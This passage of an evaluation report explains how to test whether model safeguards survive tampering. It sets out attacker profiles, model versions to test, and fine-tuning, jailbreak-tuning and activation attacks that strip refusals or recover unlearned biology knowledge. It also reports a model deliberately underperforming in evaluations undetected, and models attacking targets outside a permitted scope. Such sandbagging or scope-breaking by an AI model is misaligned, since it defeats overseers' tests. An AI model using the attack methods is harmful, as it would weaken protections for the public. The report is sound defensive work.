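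Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works, though they don't prove it. The evidence is stronger when the attackers knew how the defence worked, had time to adapt and tried several different methods. A hundred repeats of one method are weaker evidence. Readers need to know which attacks the team tried in order to interpret the failures. Earlier studies could not be compared because their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success differed too much. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, was a response to this problem. Failed tests for dangerous capabilities in general don't prove safety either. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

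### Describing the attacker

Testers should choose the family of attacks based on a description of the attacker. Developers' published descriptions are often too vague for this. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found that Magic, a coding-AI company, gave one of the more detailed profiles for cyberattacks: a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Some companies described no attacker. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and a tester can't tell from "well-resourced" whether to allow a model five attempts at a task or a hundred.

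Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The money levels are divided at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and draw on what real terrorist and criminal operations cost. The time levels run from under a day to more than six months.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four simpler groups. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, so it partly addresses Zhang's complaint that open-weight developers had largely stayed out of this discussion. The table adds people who weaken safety by accident, whom Zhang's taxonomy omits because it covers only malicious actors. The table's budgets are one plausible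 way to match the groups to Zhang's levels.

| Attacker and purpose | Skill, data and computing | Budget for the test | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customiser with no harmful purpose | Common fine-tuning tools and harmless data | The cost of an ordinary customisation | Typical fine-tuning runs, followed by the original refusal tests |
| Ordinary user seeking harmful help | No training; published jailbreaks and modified copies | Under $1,000 and up to a week | Prompting of the released model and of a version without refusals |
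| Skilled developer removing safeguards | One machine, LoRA and public data | Up to $50,000 and a month | Many fine-tuning runs with different methods and settings |
| Professional team adding harmful capability | Full fine-tuning and software for running agents | Up to $1 million and six months | Training of all the weights, with tools and specialist help |
| Well-funded group with a major harmful goal | Private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Over $1 million and more than six months | Large training runs with new data and subject experts |

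To measure the risk from a customiser, the evaluator should run a range of ordinary fine-tuning jobs and report how often and how badly safety declines. The minimum in the formula is the wrong quantity here, because someone who fine-tunes a model on discharge letters isn't looking for the easiest way to break it.

When the red team represents a deliberate attacker, the attacker's money and time limit how much computing the team may use and how many attempts it may make, and the attacker's technical skill determines which methods it may try. Zhang suggests giving the model the steps that an attacker with subject knowledge could already do alone, so that it doesn't fail at steps where the attacker needs no help. To represent an organised group, the red team could divide the work among several people over repeated sessions. Testers also need time to get used to the equipment, or the result will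 understate what a practised attacker could do.

Two of Zhang's examples show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is not enough to describe an attacker. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has several months but less than $1,000. This person needs little help with textbook facts, so the test should focus on help with planning and use expert participants. The other is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million who want a quick return from hacking. They know less about their targets, so the test should measure how much the model speeds up their research over a few days.

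Zhang's scale probably overstates the skill that fine-tuning requires. It places direct changes to the weights at the expert level, the fourth of five, while Tse and colleagues expect skilled developers to use LoRA with publicly available tools. The attacks on Llama described earlier, whose costs fall within Zhang's lowest money level, support Tse and colleagues' view, at least for removing refusals.

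Adding a capability that the model never had can require much more, and the attacker's data may then matter more than their computing power. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it would be to obtain training data. An evaluator should therefore specify the attacker's data separately from their budget, for example by limiting one set of attacks to public text and giving another set material from specialists. The seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker when it tested gpt-oss falls within Zhang's $1 million to $10 million level.

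### A model that refuses but is cheap to attack

A hypothetical developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests and has suppressed the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It claims that the model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. It also claims that a skilled developer with public data would have to spend at least $10,000 on computing to raise the model's score on a test of the subject from 30% to 60%.

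The red team sends 1,000 harmful requests to the released model, which refuses 980 of them, so the refusal claim holds. The team then tries three fine-tuning attacks:

| Attack | Weight updates | Computing cost | Final score | Reaches 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | $700 | 38% | No |
| B | 3,000 | $400 | 61% | Yes |
| C | 600 | $80 | 63% | Yes |

The recovery cost for this family is the smaller of $400 and $80, so the claimed $10,000 is 125 times too high. The refusal result still stands, because the released model hasn't changed. If the team had stopped after attack A, it would have had no evidence against the second claim and very little for it, because it would have spent only $700 of the supposed $10,000. The $80 figure is only an upper bound, since a fourth attack might succeed for $20.

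These results leave the other two claims open. A score of 63% on an exam doesn't show that the model can help with a long practical task, and the release might still add little risk if better models without safeguards were already available.

### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the risk

Most people who download a model never try to make it dangerous, so a test in which experts spend months trying to do so is a poor guide to their behavior. Tse and colleagues write that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A developer who treated every worst-case result as a forecast could withhold a useful model because of something very few people would or could do.

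A worst-case test is the right test for a claim that attackers with a given budget can't restore a capability, because one attacker who can makes the claim false. It doesn't estimate how often harm will happen, and an evaluator who presents it that way is exaggerating. For a claim about ordinary customers, the evaluator should run ordinary fine-tuning. As Zhang argues, a test is realistic only in relation to a particular attacker. Tse and colleagues accordingly ask developers to analyse marginal risk as well as the worst case.

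Ordinary users also can't be separated from skilled attackers as cleanly as the objection requires. Tse and colleagues note that anyone can download a copy from which a professional team has already stripped the safeguards, so a test for ordinary misuse should include the modified versions that more skilled people are likely to share. This reasoning is strongest for the removal of refusals, because a group that had spent a million dollars on a dangerous capability might well keep the model to itself.

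## Choosing the version of the model to test and giving testers access

After settling the claim and the attacker, an evaluator must choose which version of the model to test. One release can include several versions that share most of their weights but behave very differently. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and blocks some biology and hacking tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. A refusal from Fable would therefore be poor evidence of what Mythos can do.

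### What each version shows

Testing the hosted product, with all its filters and account checks, shows what an ordinary customer can get, so it is the right version to test for claims about the service. Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is such a claim. But a filter can block a request whether or not the model could have answered it, so tests of the product are a poor measure of the model's capability. Limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few results for sound statistics, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

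For an open-weight model, the team has to test the released weights without filters. For a closed model, testing both the model without filters and the full product shows how much protection the filters add. If the model alone complies with 20% of harmful requests and the full product with 1%, the filters stop 95% of the harmful answers that refusal training lets through. An attacker who got around the filters would then get answers to 20% of those requests instead of 1%.

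Developers can make a helpful-only version by leaving refusals out of post-training or by training the finished model to comply. Testers use it to find out what the model can already do. They should still count its refusals, since some can remain. They should also compare its scores on ordinary tasks with the released model's, because the different training may have made it less capable.

The team needs an adversarially fine-tuned version to test how hard it is for an outsider to remove refusals and what an attacker could teach the model, because the helpful-only version shows neither. The team should make this version with the data, methods and budget of the attacker it represents. If customers can fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, the team should use that service, because its checks on uploaded data are part of the defence.

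Testing the base model shows what the model learned in pretraining, before later training added skills and refusals. Attackers can sometimes start from the base model. For example, Meta published the base models of Llama 2 as well as the chat versions, so anyone could download a Llama 2 without refusal training.

A twin is a second model that the developer trains in the same way but without the safeguard under test. Suppose a model with filtered pretraining data scores 30% on an exam about the filtered subject and 45% after fine-tuning. The second score is hard to interpret by itself. If an unfiltered twin scores 50% before fine-tuning and 55% after it, the filter lowered the score by 20 points before fine-tuning and by 10 points after it. A twin for a pretraining safeguard is expensive because it requires a second pretraining run. A developer may be able to afford one only for a small model,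 and the result may not carry over to a large one.

The table matches these versions to three kinds of release: a hosted model that customers use through an application programming interface (API), a hosted model that they can also fine-tune, and an open-weight model.

| Version | What it reveals | What it misses | API release | API release with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
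| Hosted product | What a customer can get despite all the safeguards | Abilities that filters or refusals hide | Essential | Essential | Only if the developer also hosts the model |
| Released weights without filters | How well refusal training works alone | Abilities behind the refusals | Useful for judging the filters | Useful for judging the filters | Essential |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can already do | The cost of removing refusals, and abilities an attacker could add | Essential for capability claims | Essential for capability claims | Essential for capability claims |
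| Base model | Knowledge and habits from pretraining | Skills from post-training | Optional | Optional | Essential if the developer publishes it or credits pretraining with the model's safety |
| Adversarially fine-tuned version | What an attacker can restore or add | Attacks that nobody tried | Useful as a safety margin and in case of theft | Essential, through the customers' own service | Essential |
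| Twin without the safeguard | How much difference the safeguard makes | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | For claims about one safeguard | For claims about one safeguard | For claims about one safeguard |

### Prompting a base model

A base model only continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the tester has to write text that the answer would naturally follow. For example, instead of asking "What is the capital of Norway?", the tester writes "The capital of Norway is" and the model finishes the sentence.

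Worked examples help when the form of the answer is less obvious. The prompt "Peru: Lima. Kenya: Nairobi. Norway:" shows the task and the form of the answer without an instruction. For a multiple-choice exam, the tester can put a few solved questions before the real one and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. That way, the model doesn't lose marks for rambling instead of choosing a letter.

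Poor prompting can hide a base model's knowledge. Suppose a model would score 60% on a four-choice exam if all its replies were usable, but only half are. It scores 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a careless evaluator concludes that it lacks knowledge of the subject. To check for this, the team can use the same format for easy questions on a harmless subject that the pretraining data certainly covered. If the model scores near 25% there too, the prompt is probably at fault. The team should also try several formats and report the best result as well as the average, because a claim that the model lacks knowledge is a claim about the best it can do.

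Worked examples are less suitable for long tasks in which the model has to use tools and react to what happens. For these tasks, evaluators may first have to train the base model on harmless instructions, as an attacker probably would. They should then report the result as a score for a fine-tuned version.

It is even harder to test whether a base model tends to comply with harmful requests, because the prompt influences the result. Worked examples encourage the model to comply if they show helpful answers and to refuse if they show refusals. Qi and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that starting each reply with a stock refusal can make a base model look almost safe. Base-model scores for a model with safety pretraining, such as SafeLM, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the form of the prompts.

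### Why test the weights of a closed model

Testing how a closed model behaves when its weights are changed is useful even if customers can't change them, because prompting alone can only put a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test, so an attacker may find one that works better than anything the red team tried.

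*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) suggests following the example of engineers, who design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. Changing a model's weights or activations stresses its safeguards more than most prompts do, and may expose behaviour that an undiscovered prompt could also trigger.

A model may also hide its abilities from testers who only prompt it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that the model does so unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability. Charnock and colleagues write that access to a model's internals has been the most useful kind of access for uncovering such underperformance, though the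 evidence comes from open models.

Theft is a more direct reason to test the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. A group that can steal weights from a well-defended company probably also has the skill and money to fine-tune them, so the test should assume a capable attacker. The test would show how much harm a theft could lead to, but estimating how likely a theft is requires a separate assessment of the company's security.

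### How well fine-tuning results predict prompt attacks

Che and colleagues compared the results of attacks on a model's weights and activations with those of prompt attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget a subject, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. To measure what remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that another team had published, for a total of 65 models.

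They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, one written by hand and the others found by automated search. The other six changed the model. Two altered its activations, one deleted its least important weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it adversarially, one with LoRA and the other by training all the weights.

Before the attacks, unlearning seemed to have worked. The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, near the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest prompt attack on each version raised its score by 1 to 14 points, while the strongest attack on the weights or activations added 31 to 47 points for seven of the eight methods. The version that best combined forgetting with general ability scored 26% before the attacks, 28% after the strongest prompt attack and 66% after the strongest attack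 on its weights or activations. The eighth method was designed to resist fine-tuning, and its score rose only from 28% to 36%, but that model had lost so much fluency that Che and colleagues considered its resistance unremarkable.

Much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge must have stayed in the weights. A single weight update on 64 passages raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and so little text could hardly have taught the model that much biology. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 updates, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. Even 50 updates is very few compared with one of the automated prompt searches, which had to run the model at least 5,120 times.

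Adversarial fine-tuning was a fairly reliable upper bound on what prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers responsible for the defences couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions show that a fine-tuning result doesn't guarantee that no prompt will do better. A team that tried only one kind of fine-tuning would probably have found more exceptions.

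The bound was also loose. An evaluator who used the 66% result above to predict the success of prompt attacks would have been 38 points too high, at least for the prompts in the study. The success of gentler changes tracked that of prompt attacks more closely from model to model. Altering activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all worked better on models that were more vulnerable to prompts. For AISI's private attack, only deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still showed a clear correlation.

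Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could also use attacks on the weights and activations. The variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%, which is a useful but modest improvement.

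This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 65 models were far from independent. All of them came from one fairly small model, and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs. The predictions also didn't carry over well to AISI's own biology evaluation, where the attack results on WMDP-Bio generally added little to what the ordinary WMDP-Bio scores already predicted.

A smaller experiment on refusals used nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but with only nine models the experiment found no reliable correlation between the two. For a closed model, then, a fine-tuning test is best used as a safety margin. If the model stays harmless after serious fine-tuning, there is less reason to fear an undiscovered prompt. If it becomes dangerous, the developer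 knows how much depends on its filters and on keeping the weights secure, but doesn't yet know whether a customer could get the same result.

### Access for outside testers

Outside testers can only test the versions that the developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, possibly from a helpful-only version with the filters off. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some internal numbers, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. With white-box access, testers can read and change activations and design their own training objectives.

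Helpful-only access is the easiest improvement on testing the public product. The developer often already has a helpful-only version and can offer it through a private API, so the weights stay on its own servers. The main security risk is that a dishonest tester, or someone who steals a tester's password, could use the model to help with a cyberattack. Logging and temporary accounts reduce that risk. Helpful-only access is enough to test what the model can already do, but not to test capabilities an attacker could add.

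Supervised fine-tuning through an API fills much of that gap. Testers upload sample requests and answers, the developer's servers train the model on them, and the testers question the fine-tuned model. The developer has to switch off its usual checks on uploaded data, or the test may measure the checks instead of the model. The team can run the customers' version of the service separately. The training data, the fine-tuned model and any successful method could all help an attacker if they leaked. Token probabilities can also reveal parts of a model's design the company wants to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues still consider this level of access "clearly within reach" for leading companies, with existing technical and legal protections.

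Testers who need the weights or activations can work at the developer's premises. This gives them the deepest access without letting them take a copy of the model away, but the company has to screen and supervise them and provide computers and staff. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies in other industries routinely manage sensitive inspections this way, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. The effort seems most justified when the decision to release a very capable model depends on the results.

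A developer that plans to release a model with open weights next month has few secrets to protect by refusing testers a copy today. It still needs to keep the copy secure, because a bad test result might lead it to cancel the release.

The length of access matters as much as the kind. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. This is a problem for fine-tuning tests, which need many runs. A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay the release. The developer may also change the model during testing, so testers should record exactly which version they had and repeat the main tests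 on the final one.

Models without safeguards need secure test environments as well as trustworthy testers. OpenAI reported that models from two companies went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI hacking evaluation that began in July 2026. AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation, and noted that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Building such environments adds to the cost of testing, whether the company or an outside team runs the tests.

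### Testing practice in 2026

Developers already test versions with weaker safeguards than the ones most customers use. Anthropic ran its September risk evaluations on Mythos 5.1 instead of the more restricted Fable 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Testing Mythos was the more cautious choice, but Mythos has safeguards too. A helpful-only version would give a better estimate of the limit of the model's capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had tested several helpful-only snapshots, snapshots with full safety training, and the final release candidate.

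Outside testing still depends on what each company decides to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even in the deepest examples it identified, outsiders had worked through an API, with some private documents, the models' written reasoning, helpful-only versions, one staff interview and private assurances from the companies. However, Charnock and colleagues cite earlier cases in which companies allowed fine-tuning on custom data. Companies can also reduce access. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) wrote that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did test Mythos 5.1, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could automate AI research.

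AISI has tested OpenAI's recent models with safeguards off for two purposes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) examined the model's tendency to attack targets outside the permitted scope. AISI turned off the hacking filters because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to observe. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Every action was simulated, so the test caused no real damage.

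The December test measured capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the hacking safeguards for all three models, so refusals and filters are unlikely to explain the difference. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

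AISI notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform for the public, with safeguards on. The December test is strong evidence of what someone could do with these models if the safeguards failed or the weights leaked. It doesn't measure how much more capable adversarial fine-tuning could make the models, or how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which would require attacking the hosted product.

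Developers of open-weight models have published less of this kind of testing, although their releases need it more. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't include tests in which someone modifies the model. They knew of only one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make a model look safe in evaluations.

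## Running a fine-tuning test that is strong enough

A fine-tuning attack can fail because the model resists it or because the testers ran it badly, and you can't tell which from the final score. For example, several defences added in post-training to survive fine-tuning did well in their inventors' tests and then failed against slightly different attacks.

### Defences built to survive fine-tuning

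Many of these defences begin with unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget a subject. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on text about the dangerous subject and tries to leave them unchanged on other text. Circuit breaking similarly scrambles the activations that would lead to a harmful answer on any subject, so that the model can't produce a coherent one. Neither method trains the model to resist further fine-tuning.

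Tampering attack resistance (TAR) does, by simulating the attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already had unlearning or refusal training and repeat four steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the harmful ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would regain less.
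4. Train on harmless text as well, to limit the damage to ordinary abilities.

If θ stands for the weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

a · average of H(attack(θ)) + b · G(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, H is high when the attacked copy has regained the harmful ability, and G is high when the original does badly on harmless text. The numbers a and b set how much H and G each count. Tracing how each original weight affects the attacked copy through every update would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights and applies the correction calculated for the copy directly to the original.

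The choice of H mattered. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's error, the error rose sharply during the first few updates of an attack and then quickly fell again. Making the attacked copy uncertain, so that it spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better and held back the simulated attacker for the whole run.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The biology scores are for WMDP-Bio, on which guessing gives 25%. The biology scores after attacks are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. LLMU is another unlearning method.

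| Defence | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

TAR cost the model more than twelve points of general knowledge, but it seemed to have solved a problem that ordinary unlearning had not.

### Choosing the kinds of attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested the published TAR model and a model protected by RepNoise, which pushes the activations for harmful questions towards random noise. Both defences failed, even though the tests mostly used attacks that the inventors had claimed their defences could withstand, with small details changed.

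The TAR team's own results already showed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the defence, but LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in an early version of the paper. Twenty of the 28 used the same dataset and differed only in their settings or method of fine-tuning. Averaging over such a set hides the attacks that work. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, even though an attacker who chooses one of those two gets 65%.

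A team should use different kinds of attack and report the worst result as well as the average. At a minimum, it should try fine-tuning all the weights, LoRA, and fine-tuning on harmless data. Casper and colleagues also list steering (changing the activations while the model runs), editing particular weights, and deleting some weights.

The set of attacks should also include some that involve no training, because an attacker will probably try the easiest methods first. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against models with fine-tuning defences from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses and recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release.

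At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning that the testers design it around how the defence works. Qi and colleagues noticed that the first few updates of some attacks on TAR were so large that they probably wrecked the model, and the defence seemed to depend on this instability. When the team kept the early training stable, the attack recovered most of the biology score every time.

### Setting the budget

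The test's budget should match the attacker the team describes. If the team assumes an attacker has three months but stops each fine-tuning run after a few minutes, it is testing a much weaker attacker.

*TamperBench* shows that testing with a small attack budget can make a defence look much stronger than it is. It tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, this reduced the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. But after a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster tested, across three models, still scored 0.82 or higher.

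Booster may still be useful against customers who weaken a model by accident, or against the limited attacks it was designed for. Qi and colleagues compare claims of limited protection to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers don't expect it to mean that nobody can open the safe.

### Searching over settings

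Fine-tuning settings include the size and number of weight updates. If the updates are too small, the model barely changes, and if they are too large, it loses its general abilities. A tester who tries only one combination of settings and sees little harmful ability afterwards may have made either mistake. Qi and colleagues found that minor changes to the training schedule turned an unreliable attack on TAR into a consistently successful one.

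The training software also matters. When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training programs with a widely used public one, the attacks on both defences became more reliable. RepNoise's program had measured the model's error on the user's question and on the filler that pads short examples to a standard length, as well as on the answer.

*TamperBench* used an automatic search that made 40 attempts for each combination of model and attack, using earlier results to choose the next settings. The search covered eight attacks, for a total of 320 training runs per model and 6,720 across all 21 models. *TamperBench* left a ninth attack, on the model's activations, out of the search because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. This is a lot of work for a small team, but each run used a small model and little data. A team testing a very large model may have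 to search on a smaller related model first, then use its remaining budget to test the most promising settings.

The search also needs a limit on how much general ability the attack may destroy. *TamperBench* accepted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the attack that looked most harmful on Qwen3 8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but would probably have been of little use to anyone.

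Picking the best of many runs can also make an attack look better than it is. Suppose forty runs all leave a model with a true score of 30%, and the team measures each on a fresh set of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best of the forty would score about 40%. To avoid this, the team should choose the best run on one set of questions and report its score on another.

### Repeating runs

Even with identical settings, two fine-tuning runs can give different results, because the software usually shuffles the examples randomly. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and a third brought the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times using the original team's code. The reported scores fell within the range of their results, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's 70%.

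The RepNoise team could not have noticed this problem by repeating its test, because its program didn't shuffle the data and gave the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the most successful attack runs at two of the three update sizes made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model subjected to the same attack.

If an attack succeeds in a fraction p of runs, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An attack that works one time in five has a 20% chance of succeeding in a single run and a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. Five failures in a row are still weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45% of the time would fail all five runs in about one test out of twenty. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying, and an attack with a one-in-five success rate needs on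 average only five times as many runs as a reliable one.

Repeating every run of a large search would take too much compute. A reasonable compromise is to run each setting once, then repeat the best few and any that failed in an odd way, such as with a sudden jump in the model's error.

### Deciding when to stop

The team should set its stopping rule before the first run, or it may be tempted to stop when the result suits it. One confirmed success refutes the developer's claim, though the team may still want to look for an attack that uses less of the attacker's budget. If no attack succeeds, the team should normally continue until it has used up that budget.

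Stopping a run early because it is going badly can miss a later recovery, as the error curves for TAR show. But training for too long can damage the model and lower its score again. Testers can handle both problems by saving and testing the model at regular intervals, keeping the best version that still has its general abilities, and continuing for some time after progress seems to have stopped.

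### What held up in *TamperBench*

*TamperBench* applies most of these precautions to many models, which makes its results more informative than tests run by a defence's own developers. Its 21 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and come from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences: TAR, circuit breaking, an extension of circuit breaking called CRL, and two methods that disturb a model's activations during training, LAT and ReFAT.

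Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the models on harmless text, one with LoRA and one by updating all the weights. Two more did the same with harmful examples, and a fifth used harmful examples in French. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to respond to a particular jailbreak. The last changed the model's activations without changing its weights. StrongREJECT scored the replies, with higher scores for those that complied with a harmful request in a specific and convincing way.

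At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's general ability. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The attack on activations had a fairly mild effect on the larger models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, though less than the deliberate attacks did.

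Among the published defences, only TAR made a clear difference. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and it refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10%. But before any attack it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24% with a grader that allowed for this. CRL lost less safety than the original after harmless fine-tuning but did no better against malicious attacks. With circuit breaking, LAT or ReFAT, refusal rates after malicious attacks were about the same as without a defence.

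The makers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, lower than with TAR, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The rebuilt defences used the settings from the original papers, so better tuning might help a little, as it did for Booster against the weak attack.

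After malicious attacks, base models were not consistently more or less harmful than post-trained ones. Qwen3 4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and its base model 0.84, but the instruction-trained Llama models tended to end up more harmful than their base models. The smallest models had lower scores, mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality, not because they refused more.

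Larger models don't seem to be safer. In preliminary tests with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families. This evidence is more limited because each larger model was tested with only one or two attacks. The experiments also measured only whether refusals survived, so little can be inferred from them about models that lack dangerous knowledge because of data filtering.

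### Whether training revealed knowledge or taught it

Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on a biology exam and 65% after an attacker fine-tunes it on biology texts. The fine-tuning may have recovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or the model may have learned it from the texts. The difference may not matter to an attacker who has the texts. But the developer's claim to have removed the knowledge is false only if it was still in the weights, and an attacker without good texts could get the same result only in that case.

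Sometimes changing the question format is enough to show that a model still has the knowledge. An early version of the TAR model scored close to 25% on the standard biology test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answers, it scored more than 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version didn't have this weakness, but it had become too cautious about harmless biology.

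Fine-tuning on unrelated data is another useful control, since it can't teach the missing subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that it almost completely restored the performance of models treated with RMU or LLMU. Qi and colleagues got similar results for the newer defences. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and TAR's biology score largely returned after training on text that the defence was supposed to leave alone. If unrelated data has no effect, the knowledge may still be there but need a more closely related prompt or dataset to bring it out.

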